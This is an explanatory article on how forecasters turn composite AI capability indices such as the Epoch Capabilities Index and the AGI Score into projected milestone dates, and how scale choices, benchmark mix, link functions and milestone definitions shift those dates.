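# Forecasting AI Milestone Dates from Composite Capability Indices

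## What a composite capability index is and how a trend line becomes a date

A composite capability index combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method, and most cover a narrow skill, such as school mathematics or repairing software. An index allows researchers to compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress and refits the index as new results come in.

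Forecasters use an index of this kind to estimate the dates of future milestones. They plot the best models' scores against their release dates, fit a line through the points, and extend it to the date when it reaches a score they take to represent some level of ability, such as a human expert's. The calculation is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in the numbers that go into it.

Epoch AI draws such lines itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Epoch and Google DeepMind, sets out the statistical method behind the ECI and projects the trend three years ahead. The paper also aims to provide early warning if AI systems start to speed up AI research, since the index should then begin to climb faster and someone watching it might notice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,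 2026), a RAND report for which language models wrote the main draft, advises policymakers to build scenarios around forecasts and to agree in advance on observable events that would make them revisit their plans, and it warns against optimising for a single date.

Forecasters were extrapolating benchmark results before the index existed. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used the benchmark results of eight language models of different sizes, reported in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, to project how larger models would score. He later compared the projections with results from Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. He projected scores against model scale, so a reader who wanted a year had to estimate separately when somebody would train a model that large. Plotting an index against release dates removes that step but leaves out whatever drives the trend.

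### Why a single benchmark cannot carry a long trend

Two models will both score 0% on a test that is far too hard for them, and 100% on one that is far too easy, even if one model is much better than the other. Epoch AI explains in its introduction to the method that a benchmark separates models only while they score in the middle of its range, and that they pass through the middle quickly. It finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that the best models score near the top, within one to three years. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

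The figures below come from Epoch AI's data when the index covered 147 models. GSM8K consists of school word problems, the OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American competition for strong high-school students, and FrontierMath goes up to research-level mathematics. A dash marks a missing result.

| Model | Release | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | April 2023 | 95.0 | 7% | – | – |
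| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1 (medium effort) | December 2024 | 140.8 | – | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | August 2025 | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

A forecaster in June 2024 who drew a straight line through the OTIS exam scores of GPT-4 (1%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7%, fifteen months later) would have predicted a score of about 12% in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 87% that month. A later forecaster who drew the line through the scores of o1 and GPT-5 would have it reach 100% about seven months after GPT-5, and beyond that point the exam can't measure further progress.

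Scores on GSM8K were already close to the maximum when GPT-4 came out, and more than a year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored close to zero on FrontierMath. No single test covers the whole period from 2023 to 2025, but together they do, because some models were scored on more than one. GPT-4 links GSM8K to the OTIS exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet links the OTIS exam to FrontierMath. Ho and colleagues call this "stitching".

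### The equation behind the ECI

The method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It rests on one equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The letter *m* stands for a model and *b* for a benchmark. $C_m$ is the model's capability, the number that becomes its index score. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's steepness (Epoch calls it "benchmark slope"), which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is used here as the link function, which converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. The shape of this curve is an assumption that affects the final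 date.

When capability equals difficulty, the gap is zero and the expected score is 50%. For other cases, Epoch AI's *Methodology* supplies two convenient benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. One is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with a steepness of 0.21. The other is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with a steepness of 0.08. Take a model with an ECI of 150:

- On ARC-AGI the gap of 4.6 points, times 0.21, gives 0.966, and σ(0.966) is 0.72. The expected score is 72%.
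- On WeirdML the same gap times 0.08 gives 0.368, and σ(0.368) is 0.59. The expected score is 59%.

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Because ARC-AGI is steeper, it distinguishes sharply between models near its own difficulty but is nearly useless for comparing models far from it. By the same equation, a model with an ECI of 162 should score 97% on ARC-AGI, and one with an ECI of 170 a little over 99%. Those eight points, more than half a year of progress at the recent rate, would raise the score by about two percentage points.

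Researchers have only the scores, so they estimate the capabilities, difficulties and steepness values that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues did this by least squares, with a small penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian modelling, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the mean of that range as the model's ECI. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside those limits carry little information.

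This fit uses neither release dates nor the amount of computing power behind a model. Because the method assumes no trend over time, if the scores of successive record-holders fall near a straight line when plotted against time, the straightness is a finding about the models and the benchmarks.

### Two fixed points and the size of a unit

The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness value also leaves the scores the same. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, much as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

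Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. On the resulting Rosetta scale GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. For the ECI, Epoch AI fixed the same two models at rounder numbers: 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The two scales measure the same thing in different units, so the conversion takes one division. A gap of 0.84 Rosetta units corresponds to 20 ECI points, and one unit is worth about 24 points:

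$$\text{ECI}\approx 130+23.8\times(C-1.81)$$

OpenAI's o3 is a fair test of the formula. Its Rosetta score of 2.51 converts to 146.7, and Epoch's September 2026 table lists it at 147.1. Other scores may match less closely, because Epoch has changed the fitting method and added data since the paper came out. The anchor is also slightly mismatched, because the paper's 2.65 is the score for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Epoch set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150. Epoch's early data put the two settings only 0.4 points apart.

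Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 of the older units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Using the formula, this converts to 13 ECI points a year, with a range of about 11 to 16.

Epoch AI stresses that an ECI score means nothing on its own. The scale has no maximum, and a score of 150 means only that a model performs like GPT-5. Differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch has said that it may revisit the scale's two fixed points, so anyone who quotes a score of 170 or 200 should note which version of the index it comes from.

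### From the frontier series to a date

A forecast of the best available ability needs only the frontier series, which consists of the models that had the highest index score on the day of their release. Most models don't qualify. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model that scored 141, on the same day as GPT-5. Including it would lower the trend line without reflecting any change in what the best systems can do. Strong models are also left out if a higher-scoring model is already available. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June.

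In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 frontier reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The models run from OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, to Claude Fable 5. The slope of this frontier series is 14.2 points a year, which Epoch rounds to 14. Epoch's separate line for earlier models without such reasoning rises by only 6 points a year, so the slope depends heavily on where the fit starts.

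A projected date then needs three ingredients: an index, a milestone score on that index, and a trend, which supplies both a current level and a slope. The distance still to cover, divided by the yearly gain, gives the waiting time:

$$\text{date}=\text{today}+\frac{\text{milestone}-\text{current level}}{\text{slope}}$$

This example uses a score of 200 as the milestone. It is an arbitrary round number, and no one has shown that a model scoring 200 would match an expert or transform an economy. Epoch's trend line is at 168.8 on 3 December 2026, which leaves 31.2 points. At 14.2 points a year, the line reaches 200 after 2.2 years, in February 2029.

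The Rosetta paper made a similar forecast a year earlier. Ho and colleagues expected a score of about 4.4 units by October 2028, which converts to an ECI of roughly 192. Epoch's newer trend line passes 195 that month. The two forecasts are hardly independent, since both use Epoch's collection of benchmark scores, but the extra year of data did not change the projection much. Ho and colleagues called their forecast naive because it does not account for what keeps the trend going.

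Pairing a "current level" with the wrong start date can shift the forecast by months. The December figure of 168.8 is a point on the trend line, and no model in Epoch's September data scored that high. The newest model in the fit dates from 9 June 2026, so the December figure is already a projection of almost six months. (Newer models have come out since. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI.) Starting from a measured score, Claude Fable 5's 162.5, and counting from June gives late January 2029, about two weeks earlier than the baseline. Combining the June score with the December date gives July 2029, a delay of five months caused only by the outdated score.

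The formula also shows how errors in the other two inputs, the milestone and the slope, affect the date. An error in the milestone moves the date by the size of the error divided by the slope, so a milestone set five points too high or too low shifts the date by 5/14.2 of a year, or 4.2 months, however far away the milestone is. An error in the slope shifts the date more when the wait is longer, because it changes the wait by a percentage. A slope that is 7% too high makes the wait about 7% too short. The table compares the two kinds of error for three milestones, all with a starting date of 3 December 2026.

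| Milestone score | Date at 14.2 points a year | Delay if the milestone is 5 points higher | Delay if the slope is 13.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | September 2027 | 4.2 months | 0.7 months |
| 200 | February 2029 | 4.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 250 | August 2032 | 4.2 months | 5.2 months |

The two delays are equal when the milestone lies 66 points above the current level, at an ECI of about 235. For lower milestones, being unsure of the milestone by five points makes the forecast date more uncertain than being unsure of the slope by one point a year. The slope matters more above that score, and the difference grows as the milestone rises.

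## Choosing an index and checking how its construction affects the date

The ECI is one of several indices a forecaster could extrapolate. Another is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is built much more simply. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes version 4.0 as an average of 10 benchmarks. The ECI instead estimates a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly. A latent score has no upper limit, whereas an average of percentages can't exceed 100.

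### Why a straight line to 100 dates the end of the tests

Averaging the scores on ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the two benchmarks in the worked example above, gives a small index. The ECI equation predicts both scores for four hypothetical models, spaced one year apart on the current trend of 14.2 points a year.

| ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150.0 | 72% | 59% | 66 |
| 164.2 | 98% | 82% | 90 |
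| 178.4 | 99.9% | 93% | 97 |
| 192.6 | over 99.9% | 98% | 99 |

A forecaster who had only the first two rows would see the average rise 24 points in a year and expect it to reach 100 five months later. The equation has the average approaching 100 but never reaching it. It rises 7 points in the next year and 2 in the year after, although the models improve by the same amount every year. The forecast therefore estimates when the two tests will stop being useful, and harder tests would give a later date for the same models. A score of 100 would mark an expert or transformative system only if someone had shown that every system with full marks on those tests qualifies as one.

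In practice the average never gets near 100, because the company replaces tests as models master them. Version 4.0 replaced three saturated tests with harder ones. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which upgraded three tests, removed one, and gave more weight to multi-step tasks. Version 4.2 followed in September. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it, and added two tests of office work and long documents. Version 4.3 came out within days, with another upgrade and a new test of business workflows. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* already uses the category weights of version 5.0.

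The best score therefore rose only slightly, from 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on version 4.0 to 53 on version 4.3, where Artificial Analysis reports a tie between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists Astra at 57 in the same maximum-effort setting. The most likely reason for the change is a newer version of the index.

A forecaster who combines scores from different versions of an index in one chart can get widely different dates. Each line below joins only two published scores, too few for a real forecast, but the gaps between the resulting dates show how large the effect can be.

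| Scores joined | Points a year | Line reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 at 51 (v4.0), GPT-6 Astra at 53 (v4.3) | 3 | October 2043 |
| Claude Fable 5 at 50, GPT-6 Astra at 53 (both v4.3) | 13 | May 2030 |
| Claude Fable 5 at 50 (v4.3), GPT-6 Astra at 57 (later page) | 30 | February 2028 |

Only the middle line makes a like-for-like comparison. A forecaster using an averaged index needs every model's score on the same version, and those scores can be hard to get for old models. In an online discussion of trend lines drawn from this index, the original poster noted that Artificial Analysis labels some older scores as estimates without clearly explaining where they come from. Yafah Edelman, who works on the ECI, replied that this could be a significant problem, since the early part of the trend then rests on an unknown source. An error in the early scores changes the slope of the whole line.

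### Revisions to the ECI

The ECI changes too, though less visibly. OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 144.3 in Epoch AI's early data, when the index covered 147 models, and 147.1 in the September 2026 table. OpenAI hadn't changed the model, and the difference of nearly three points equals about two and a half months of progress at the current slope.

Ho and colleagues describe one way such shifts can happen. The newest benchmarks have few results from models that do well on them, so most of the data lies on the flat part of the curve, and they think the fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. When later models provide better data, the estimates for earlier models change too.

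The ECI scale is fixed at two points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a refit can move the milestone date even if no model has improved. Suppose a refit puts these two models 5% closer together in the underlying units. Each unit is then worth about 5% more ECI points, and every distance on the scale stretches by the same proportion. The trend line's level in December 2026 would rise from 168.8 to 169.7 and its slope from 14.2 to 14.9, so the line would reach 200 two months earlier. A score of 200 would then represent a slightly lower level of ability, which is a good reason to record the index version along with the milestone.

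### Which benchmarks enter, and how much each one counts

Epoch prefers benchmarks that test economically valuable tasks, that models have not yet saturated, and that many researchers use. For the Rosetta paper, Ho and colleagues left out systems built around a single benchmark, and where a model had results from several test set-ups, they used the highest. They say the collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly argues that studies finding only a few underlying abilities in AI models used benchmarks too narrow to show more. It favours defining a set of abilities in advance instead of extracting one from the scores.

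The mix of benchmarks in an index affects which company ranks highest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Anthropic's Claude models tend to score higher than their overall capability predicts. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models score lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models score higher. Epoch's current trend starts with an OpenAI model and ends with an Anthropic one. If the Anthropic model is still relatively strong at coding, adding new coding tests would raise the end of the trend line more than the beginning and make the projected date earlier.

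Index designers must also decide how to treat tests that a model can't take. The ECI leaves out vision benchmarks for text-only models. Someone interested in general usefulness might prefer to give those models a zero on these benchmarks, which would lower their overall scores, because being unable to process images is a real limitation.

Each benchmark in the index counts as a single result regardless of its size. MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with about 16,000 questions, enters as one average. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the fit, because the same questions and answers then count as two benchmarks. If a model's results imply an ECI of 150 on test A and 160 on test B, the estimate with equal weights is 155. Splitting B in two raises the estimate to 156.7, a difference equal to about six weeks of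 progress.

Steepness creates a much larger difference in weight. A least-squares fit tries to make the errors in predicted scores small, and an error of one ECI point changes the predicted score more where the curve is steep. Near the middle of the curve, a benchmark's weight in a model's estimate grows with the square of its steepness. With steepness values of 0.21 and 0.08, ARC-AGI counts almost seven times as much as WeirdML for a model close to their shared difficulty. This ratio is an unintended result of the equation, and it means that a few steep tests near the frontier can largely determine the scores of the newest models.

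### The penalty and the minimum number of results

The original fit includes a small regularisation penalty, which pulls the estimates towards zero. Its effect on the slope of the trend is hard to predict. If the penalty flattens a benchmark's curve, two given scores imply a larger gap in capability, but the penalty also shrinks the capability estimates. Ho and colleagues set its strength at 0.1 and do not report the slope without it.

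They also dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark results. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates barely changed, but more models had implausibly high or low scores. This matters for a forecast because the frontier series takes the highest score at each date. A model scored too low doesn't appear in the series, but one scored too high because of a few lucky results does, and it can keep out better-measured models released later.

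### How far the published checks move the date

Appendix E of the Rosetta paper contains several tests of how sensitive the fit is to its inputs. In the most useful one for forecasters, Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, and measured the slope of each fit. The median slope was 0.54 of the older units a year, against 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

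The table converts these slopes into dates for an ECI of 200. Every row starts from the same level, 168.8 on 3 December 2026. The first date is April 2029 instead of the February date given earlier because the paper's slope is a little lower than Epoch's current one.

| Version of the fit | Units a year | ECI points a year | Date for 200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.55 | 13.1 | April 2029 | – |
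| Random subsets, median | 0.54 | 12.9 | May 2029 | half a month later |
| Random subsets, low end | 0.43 | 10.2 | December 2029 | 8 months later |
| Random subsets, high end | 0.64 | 15.2 | December 2028 | 4 months earlier |
| With models from before 2023 | 0.42 | 10.0 | January 2030 | 9 months later |

So the choice of benchmarks alone can plausibly produce a one-year range of dates. Each refit on the Rosetta scale sets its own unit, so some of that range may come from the unit rather than the pace of progress. Fixing the scale with two models, as Epoch does, would remove part of it. On the other hand, random subsets of one collection share its biases. If nearly all the hard tests in the collection are about mathematics and code, the same will be true in nearly all the subsets.

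Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies had tuned their models to particular tests. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight AI developers had publicly reported a score on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for group. Ho and colleagues equate this to a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is 2.6 months, which is closer to a fifth. The difference was not statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37).

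I would not take much comfort from that result... 

With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a real effect, and a company can train for a type of task without reporting a score on that test. In any case, a constant gap of this size would shift the date by less than three months. A gap that grew every year would distort the date more, because it would raise the slope.

Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale made little difference to the estimates.

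### What another link function would do

The logistic curve is a convention, and Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability until it hits 0% or 100% and then stays there. In cross-validation, where researchers fit a curve to part of the data and predict the rest, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.8%. These results are too close to favor either one, but the two give different estimates of how far apart models are in capability.

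Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test one year, 73% the next and 88% the year after. On the logistic curve, those gains are two equal steps in capability, but on the clipped line the second step is a third smaller than the first, so a forecaster would conclude that progress had slowed. Combining many tests reduces this disagreement, since a model near the top of one test is usually in the middle of another. It helps least at the frontier, where few tests are still hard enough. The paper does not give the slope under the clipped line, so the effect on the date is unknown.

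### Whether one ECI point is always the same size

A straight-line forecast assumes that the index is an interval scale, on which a unit means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that it is not, and compares it to IQ. Test designers rank people by their results and fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by the designers' choice. He says that the choice of link function likewise determines which steps count as equal in the ECI.

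Under the equation, an equal step in ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. Ten more points multiply the odds (successes divided by failures) by 8.2 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML. If all benchmarks were equally steep, the factor would be the same on every test, and Lewis grants that the index would then be a proper scale, comparable to the Elo ratings of chess players. But it would measure how well models answer test questions, and he sees no reason why mathematical ability, say, should rise in proportion to that. If a researcher instead let every benchmark have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

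Lewis considers the choice of link function a relatively minor problem by itself. He replaced each model's ECI with its rank and found that the two correlate at about 0.97, so a chart of either looks much the same. This is reassuring for describing past progress but less so for forecasting a date, because small differences in shape grow when the line is extended beyond the data.

Epoch's trend rose from 137.2 in September 2024 to 161.9 in June 2026. Replacing the scores with their squares or their logarithms shows how much the choice of scale affects the forecast date. Both transformations keep every model in the same order, and over this range both correlate with the original scores at above 0.999. On each scale, extending a straight line through the trend's two endpoints to the transformed milestone gives a forecast date.

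| Milestone (ECI) | Straight in the logarithm | Straight in the ECI | Straight in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | July 2027 | September 2027 | November 2027 |
| 200 | August 2028 | February 2029 | September 2029 |
| 250 | January 2031 | August 2032 | December 2034 |

For a milestone of 180 the dates differ by four months, for 200 by about a year, and for 250 by almost four years. There is no special reason to use squares or logarithms, since the zero of the ECI is arbitrary, but both are mild distortions consistent with the order of the models. Any such rescaling preserves that order and the date on which the frontier passed a level it has already reached. A projection to a nearby milestone changes little, but one far beyond the best current model depends heavily on the assumption that a point at 240 is the same size as a point at 150.

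### Tests designed around current models

Lewis's larger worry is that benchmark designers aim to separate current models from one another, because a benchmark is useful only if it does so. Artificial Analysis said it made the upgrades in version 4.1 partly to "better separate frontier models". The ECI draws on benchmarks made by many groups under the same pressure.

An index could rise steadily even as progress slows if new benchmarks respond more and more sharply to small improvements and their steepness is estimated wrongly. A model that scores 73% on a test with a steepness of 0.2 is 5 points above the test's difficulty, but an estimated steepness of 0.1 would place it 10 points above. The ECI method estimates each benchmark's steepness from the data, so it can in principle distinguish this case from steady progress. As Lewis points out, however, this requires assuming that every benchmark's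 curve has the same basic shape.

Lewis ran Epoch's public code to see whether the benchmarks had changed. Those released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and about twice as steep when he switched off the regularisation. Many of the new tests involved mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they appeared around the same time as the reasoning models that do well on such tasks. The index also appears to have sped up then, and Lewis suggests that the new tests may account for part of the acceleration.

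The evidence is suggestive at best, as he acknowledges. The method may have handled the steeper benchmarks correctly, and older benchmarks may look flat because most models in the data score near the maximum. He did not try the more direct check of refitting the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks, because he thought having less data could hide the trend. The random subsets in the Rosetta paper don't settle the question because each mixes old and new benchmarks.

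A single change in test design around 2024 would mainly distort comparisons with earlier years, not the projection to 200. Epoch's fixed points are models from June 2024 and August 2025, so both the unit of the scale and the slope of 14.2 points a year come from the newer period. A further change would be more serious for the projection. If the next generation of benchmarks were again 1.5 times as steep, and the fit counted all of the added steepness as capability, the measured slope would rise to 21.3 points a year. The line would then reach 200 in May 2028, nine months early, with no change in the pace of actual progress.

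Published trends may also influence the companies they describe. *Measuring is not enough anymore* compares the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which chipmakers came to treat as a schedule. On this view, companies invest to keep up with the trend, even if none of them trains on the tests. That would make the trend steadier for as long as they can afford the investment, but a forecaster who assumed it would continue indefinitely would be wrong once they no longer could.

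### Replies to the objection

One reader of Lewis's essay commented that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. According to Lewis, Epoch agrees only in part. It accepts that things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI. But it maintains that the index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is, and that a change in its slope reflects a real change in the speed of progress.

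One result fits poorly with the claim about impressiveness. When Ho and colleagues included older models, GPT-3 scored 1.01 units, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The second jump is 1.6 times as large as the first, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that the sparse early data are unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps result from the statistical model's assumptions and needn't match anyone's impressions. Both accounts fit the facts, which makes it hard to use impressions to check the scale.

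Another commenter defended imperfect scales by comparing them to thermometers. Two thermometers that rely on different physical effects can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers calibrated them there, and disagree elsewhere. Engineers coped by building models that predicted the outcomes they needed and checking them repeatedly. The comparison suits the ECI fairly well, since its scale is also fixed at two points, 130 and 150. The ECI is weakest far outside that range. A score of 200 is 50 points above the upper fixed point, two and a half times the distance between the two, and nobody has yet been able to check the scale there.

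*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a companion essay, recommends tracking specific milestones instead of combining them into one number, and comparing sample outputs side by side to judge how much models have improved. Epoch AI's partial solution is to interpret an ECI score through the expected results on individual benchmarks. An ECI of 170, for example, corresponds to about 88% on WeirdML. This gives the score a concrete meaning, but only up to the highest level the available benchmarks can measure.

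## Choosing a milestone score on a scale with no defined top

The milestone is the only input to the date formula that forecasters can't get from the scores. They can't tell from the fitted trend which ECI value means "as good as a human" or "enough to transform an economy", and adding more benchmarks would not change that.

The zero and the unit of a capability index are conventions, so ratios between scores mean nothing. A model that scored 200 on the ECI would be a third above GPT-5, but on the Rosetta scale the same model would score 4.75 against GPT-5's 2.65, which is 79% higher. The milestone of 200 is a round number only because of Epoch's choice of units. A forecaster working on the Rosetta scale might have picked 5, which converts to an ECI of 206 and moves the projected date from February to July 2029.

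The scale has no maximum that could serve as a target. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, even after comparisons with familiar models. Forecasters therefore need another way to give a score meaning. Some place human experts' test scores on the scale or convert index points into the length of task a model can complete. Others use familiar models or very hard tests as reference points, or choose an index built with a maximum score.

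### Counting in jumps between known models

Many people have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 and have some sense of how much better GPT-5 is. Ho and colleagues suggest using that difference as a unit, so that a future model might be two "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" ahead of today's best. The jump is 1.05 on their scale, and OpenAI's o1-mini at high effort was about half a jump better than GPT-4. Unlike a raw score, a count of jumps stays the same when someone shifts or stretches the scale.

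The size of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is uncertain. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists GPT-4 at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, so the jump is 23.8 points but could be from about 20 to 29. The uncertainty grows with each jump a forecaster adds.

| Jumps beyond GPT-5 | Milestone (ECI) | Date at 14.2 points a year | Range from GPT-4's interval |
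|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.8 | April 2027 | January to August 2027 |
| 2 | 197.6 | December 2028 | May 2028 to September 2029 |
| 3 | 221.4 | August 2030 | October 2029 to October 2031 |

The choice of reference models also matters. Ho and colleagues forecast a gain of 1.65 units over three years, which they describe as three jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or two the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Measured from GPT-4, the same gain is only 1.6 jumps. The GPT-4.5 version is nearly circular as a milestone because that jump is about as large as one year of progress on the trend, so predicting three such jumps in three years only restates the slope.

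A bigger difficulty is deciding how many jumps the target requires. Ho and colleagues ask what tasks a system two jumps ahead of the best current model should be able to do, and they have no answer. They also note that people's impressions of a model reflect its speed and price, which the index leaves out. Someone who says that two more jumps would produce an expert-level system is guessing at what expert performance requires, and expressing the guess in index units does not make it more reliable.

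### Half marks on the hardest benchmark

Another way to choose a milestone is to take the hardest benchmark in the collection and ask when models will score 50% on it. The milestone score is then the benchmark's estimated difficulty. In late 2025, one of the hardest benchmarks was FrontierMath's top level, Tier 4. Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models of the time.

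Those estimates were probably too high, because most of the scores lay on the flat lower end of the S-curve. For example, if a model with an ECI of 150 scores 1% on a new test with a steepness of 0.21, the equation puts the test's difficulty at 172. Overestimating the difficulty by 20 points, at 192, would give a predicted score of almost exactly 0%, an error of one percentage point, while underestimating it by 20 points, at 152, would give a predicted score of 40%, an error of 39 points. Near-zero scores therefore show that a test is at least fairly hard, but they barely limit how high the difficulty estimate can go.

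The steepness is just as hard to estimate from such scores, and Tier 4 shows how much it affects a forecast. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted at launch for different values of steepness, using the current slope of 14.2 points a year.

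| Assumed steepness | Points from best model to difficulty | Predicted date for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (as for WeirdML) | 37 | February 2028 |
| 0.21 (as for ARC-AGI) | 14 | July 2026 |
| 0.40 (from the later scores) | 7 | January 2026 |

The steepness in the last row is the value at which a rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months fits the general trend. It is a rough figure because the corrected set has fewer problems than the original and Astra may be unusually strong at mathematics. Still, the same 5% score was compatible with forecasts two years apart, and a forecaster had no good way to choose between them at the time.

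Even a correct date would have been hard to interpret. Tier 4 was a milestone for solving difficult mathematics problems, and models have now passed it. A forecaster who used it as a proxy for expert ability in general must now either declare that ability achieved or switch to a harder test. If forecasters always base the milestone on the hardest available test, it will move whenever someone writes a harder one.

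### An index that stops at 100%

The remaining option is to define the top first and measure progress towards it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses ten broad abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to an "AGI Score", and 100% means AGI.

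GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues report the same totals on their project website and do not appear to have published a score for any later model.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
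| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 | 43 |

OpenAI released the two models 2.4 years apart, so the total rose by 12.5 points a year. At that rate the remaining 43 points would take 3.4 years, and the line would reach 100% in January 2029.

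A straight line fits any two points, so the data cannot test this forecast. The scores also depend on judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but rely on people to assess by hand whether a model can do them, and they expect different assessors to reach different totals. If an assessor gave GPT-4 three points more and GPT-5 three points less, the forecast date would move to March 2030, while the opposite changes would move it to April 2028.

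A deeper problem with the line is that three abilities in the table (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed) account for 23 of the 43 missing points but didn't improve between the two models. If each ability were extended on its own line, those three would stay where they are and the total would stop at 77% in 2032. The straight line through the totals reaches 100% only if gains in memory replace the gains in mathematics, which is already at its maximum.

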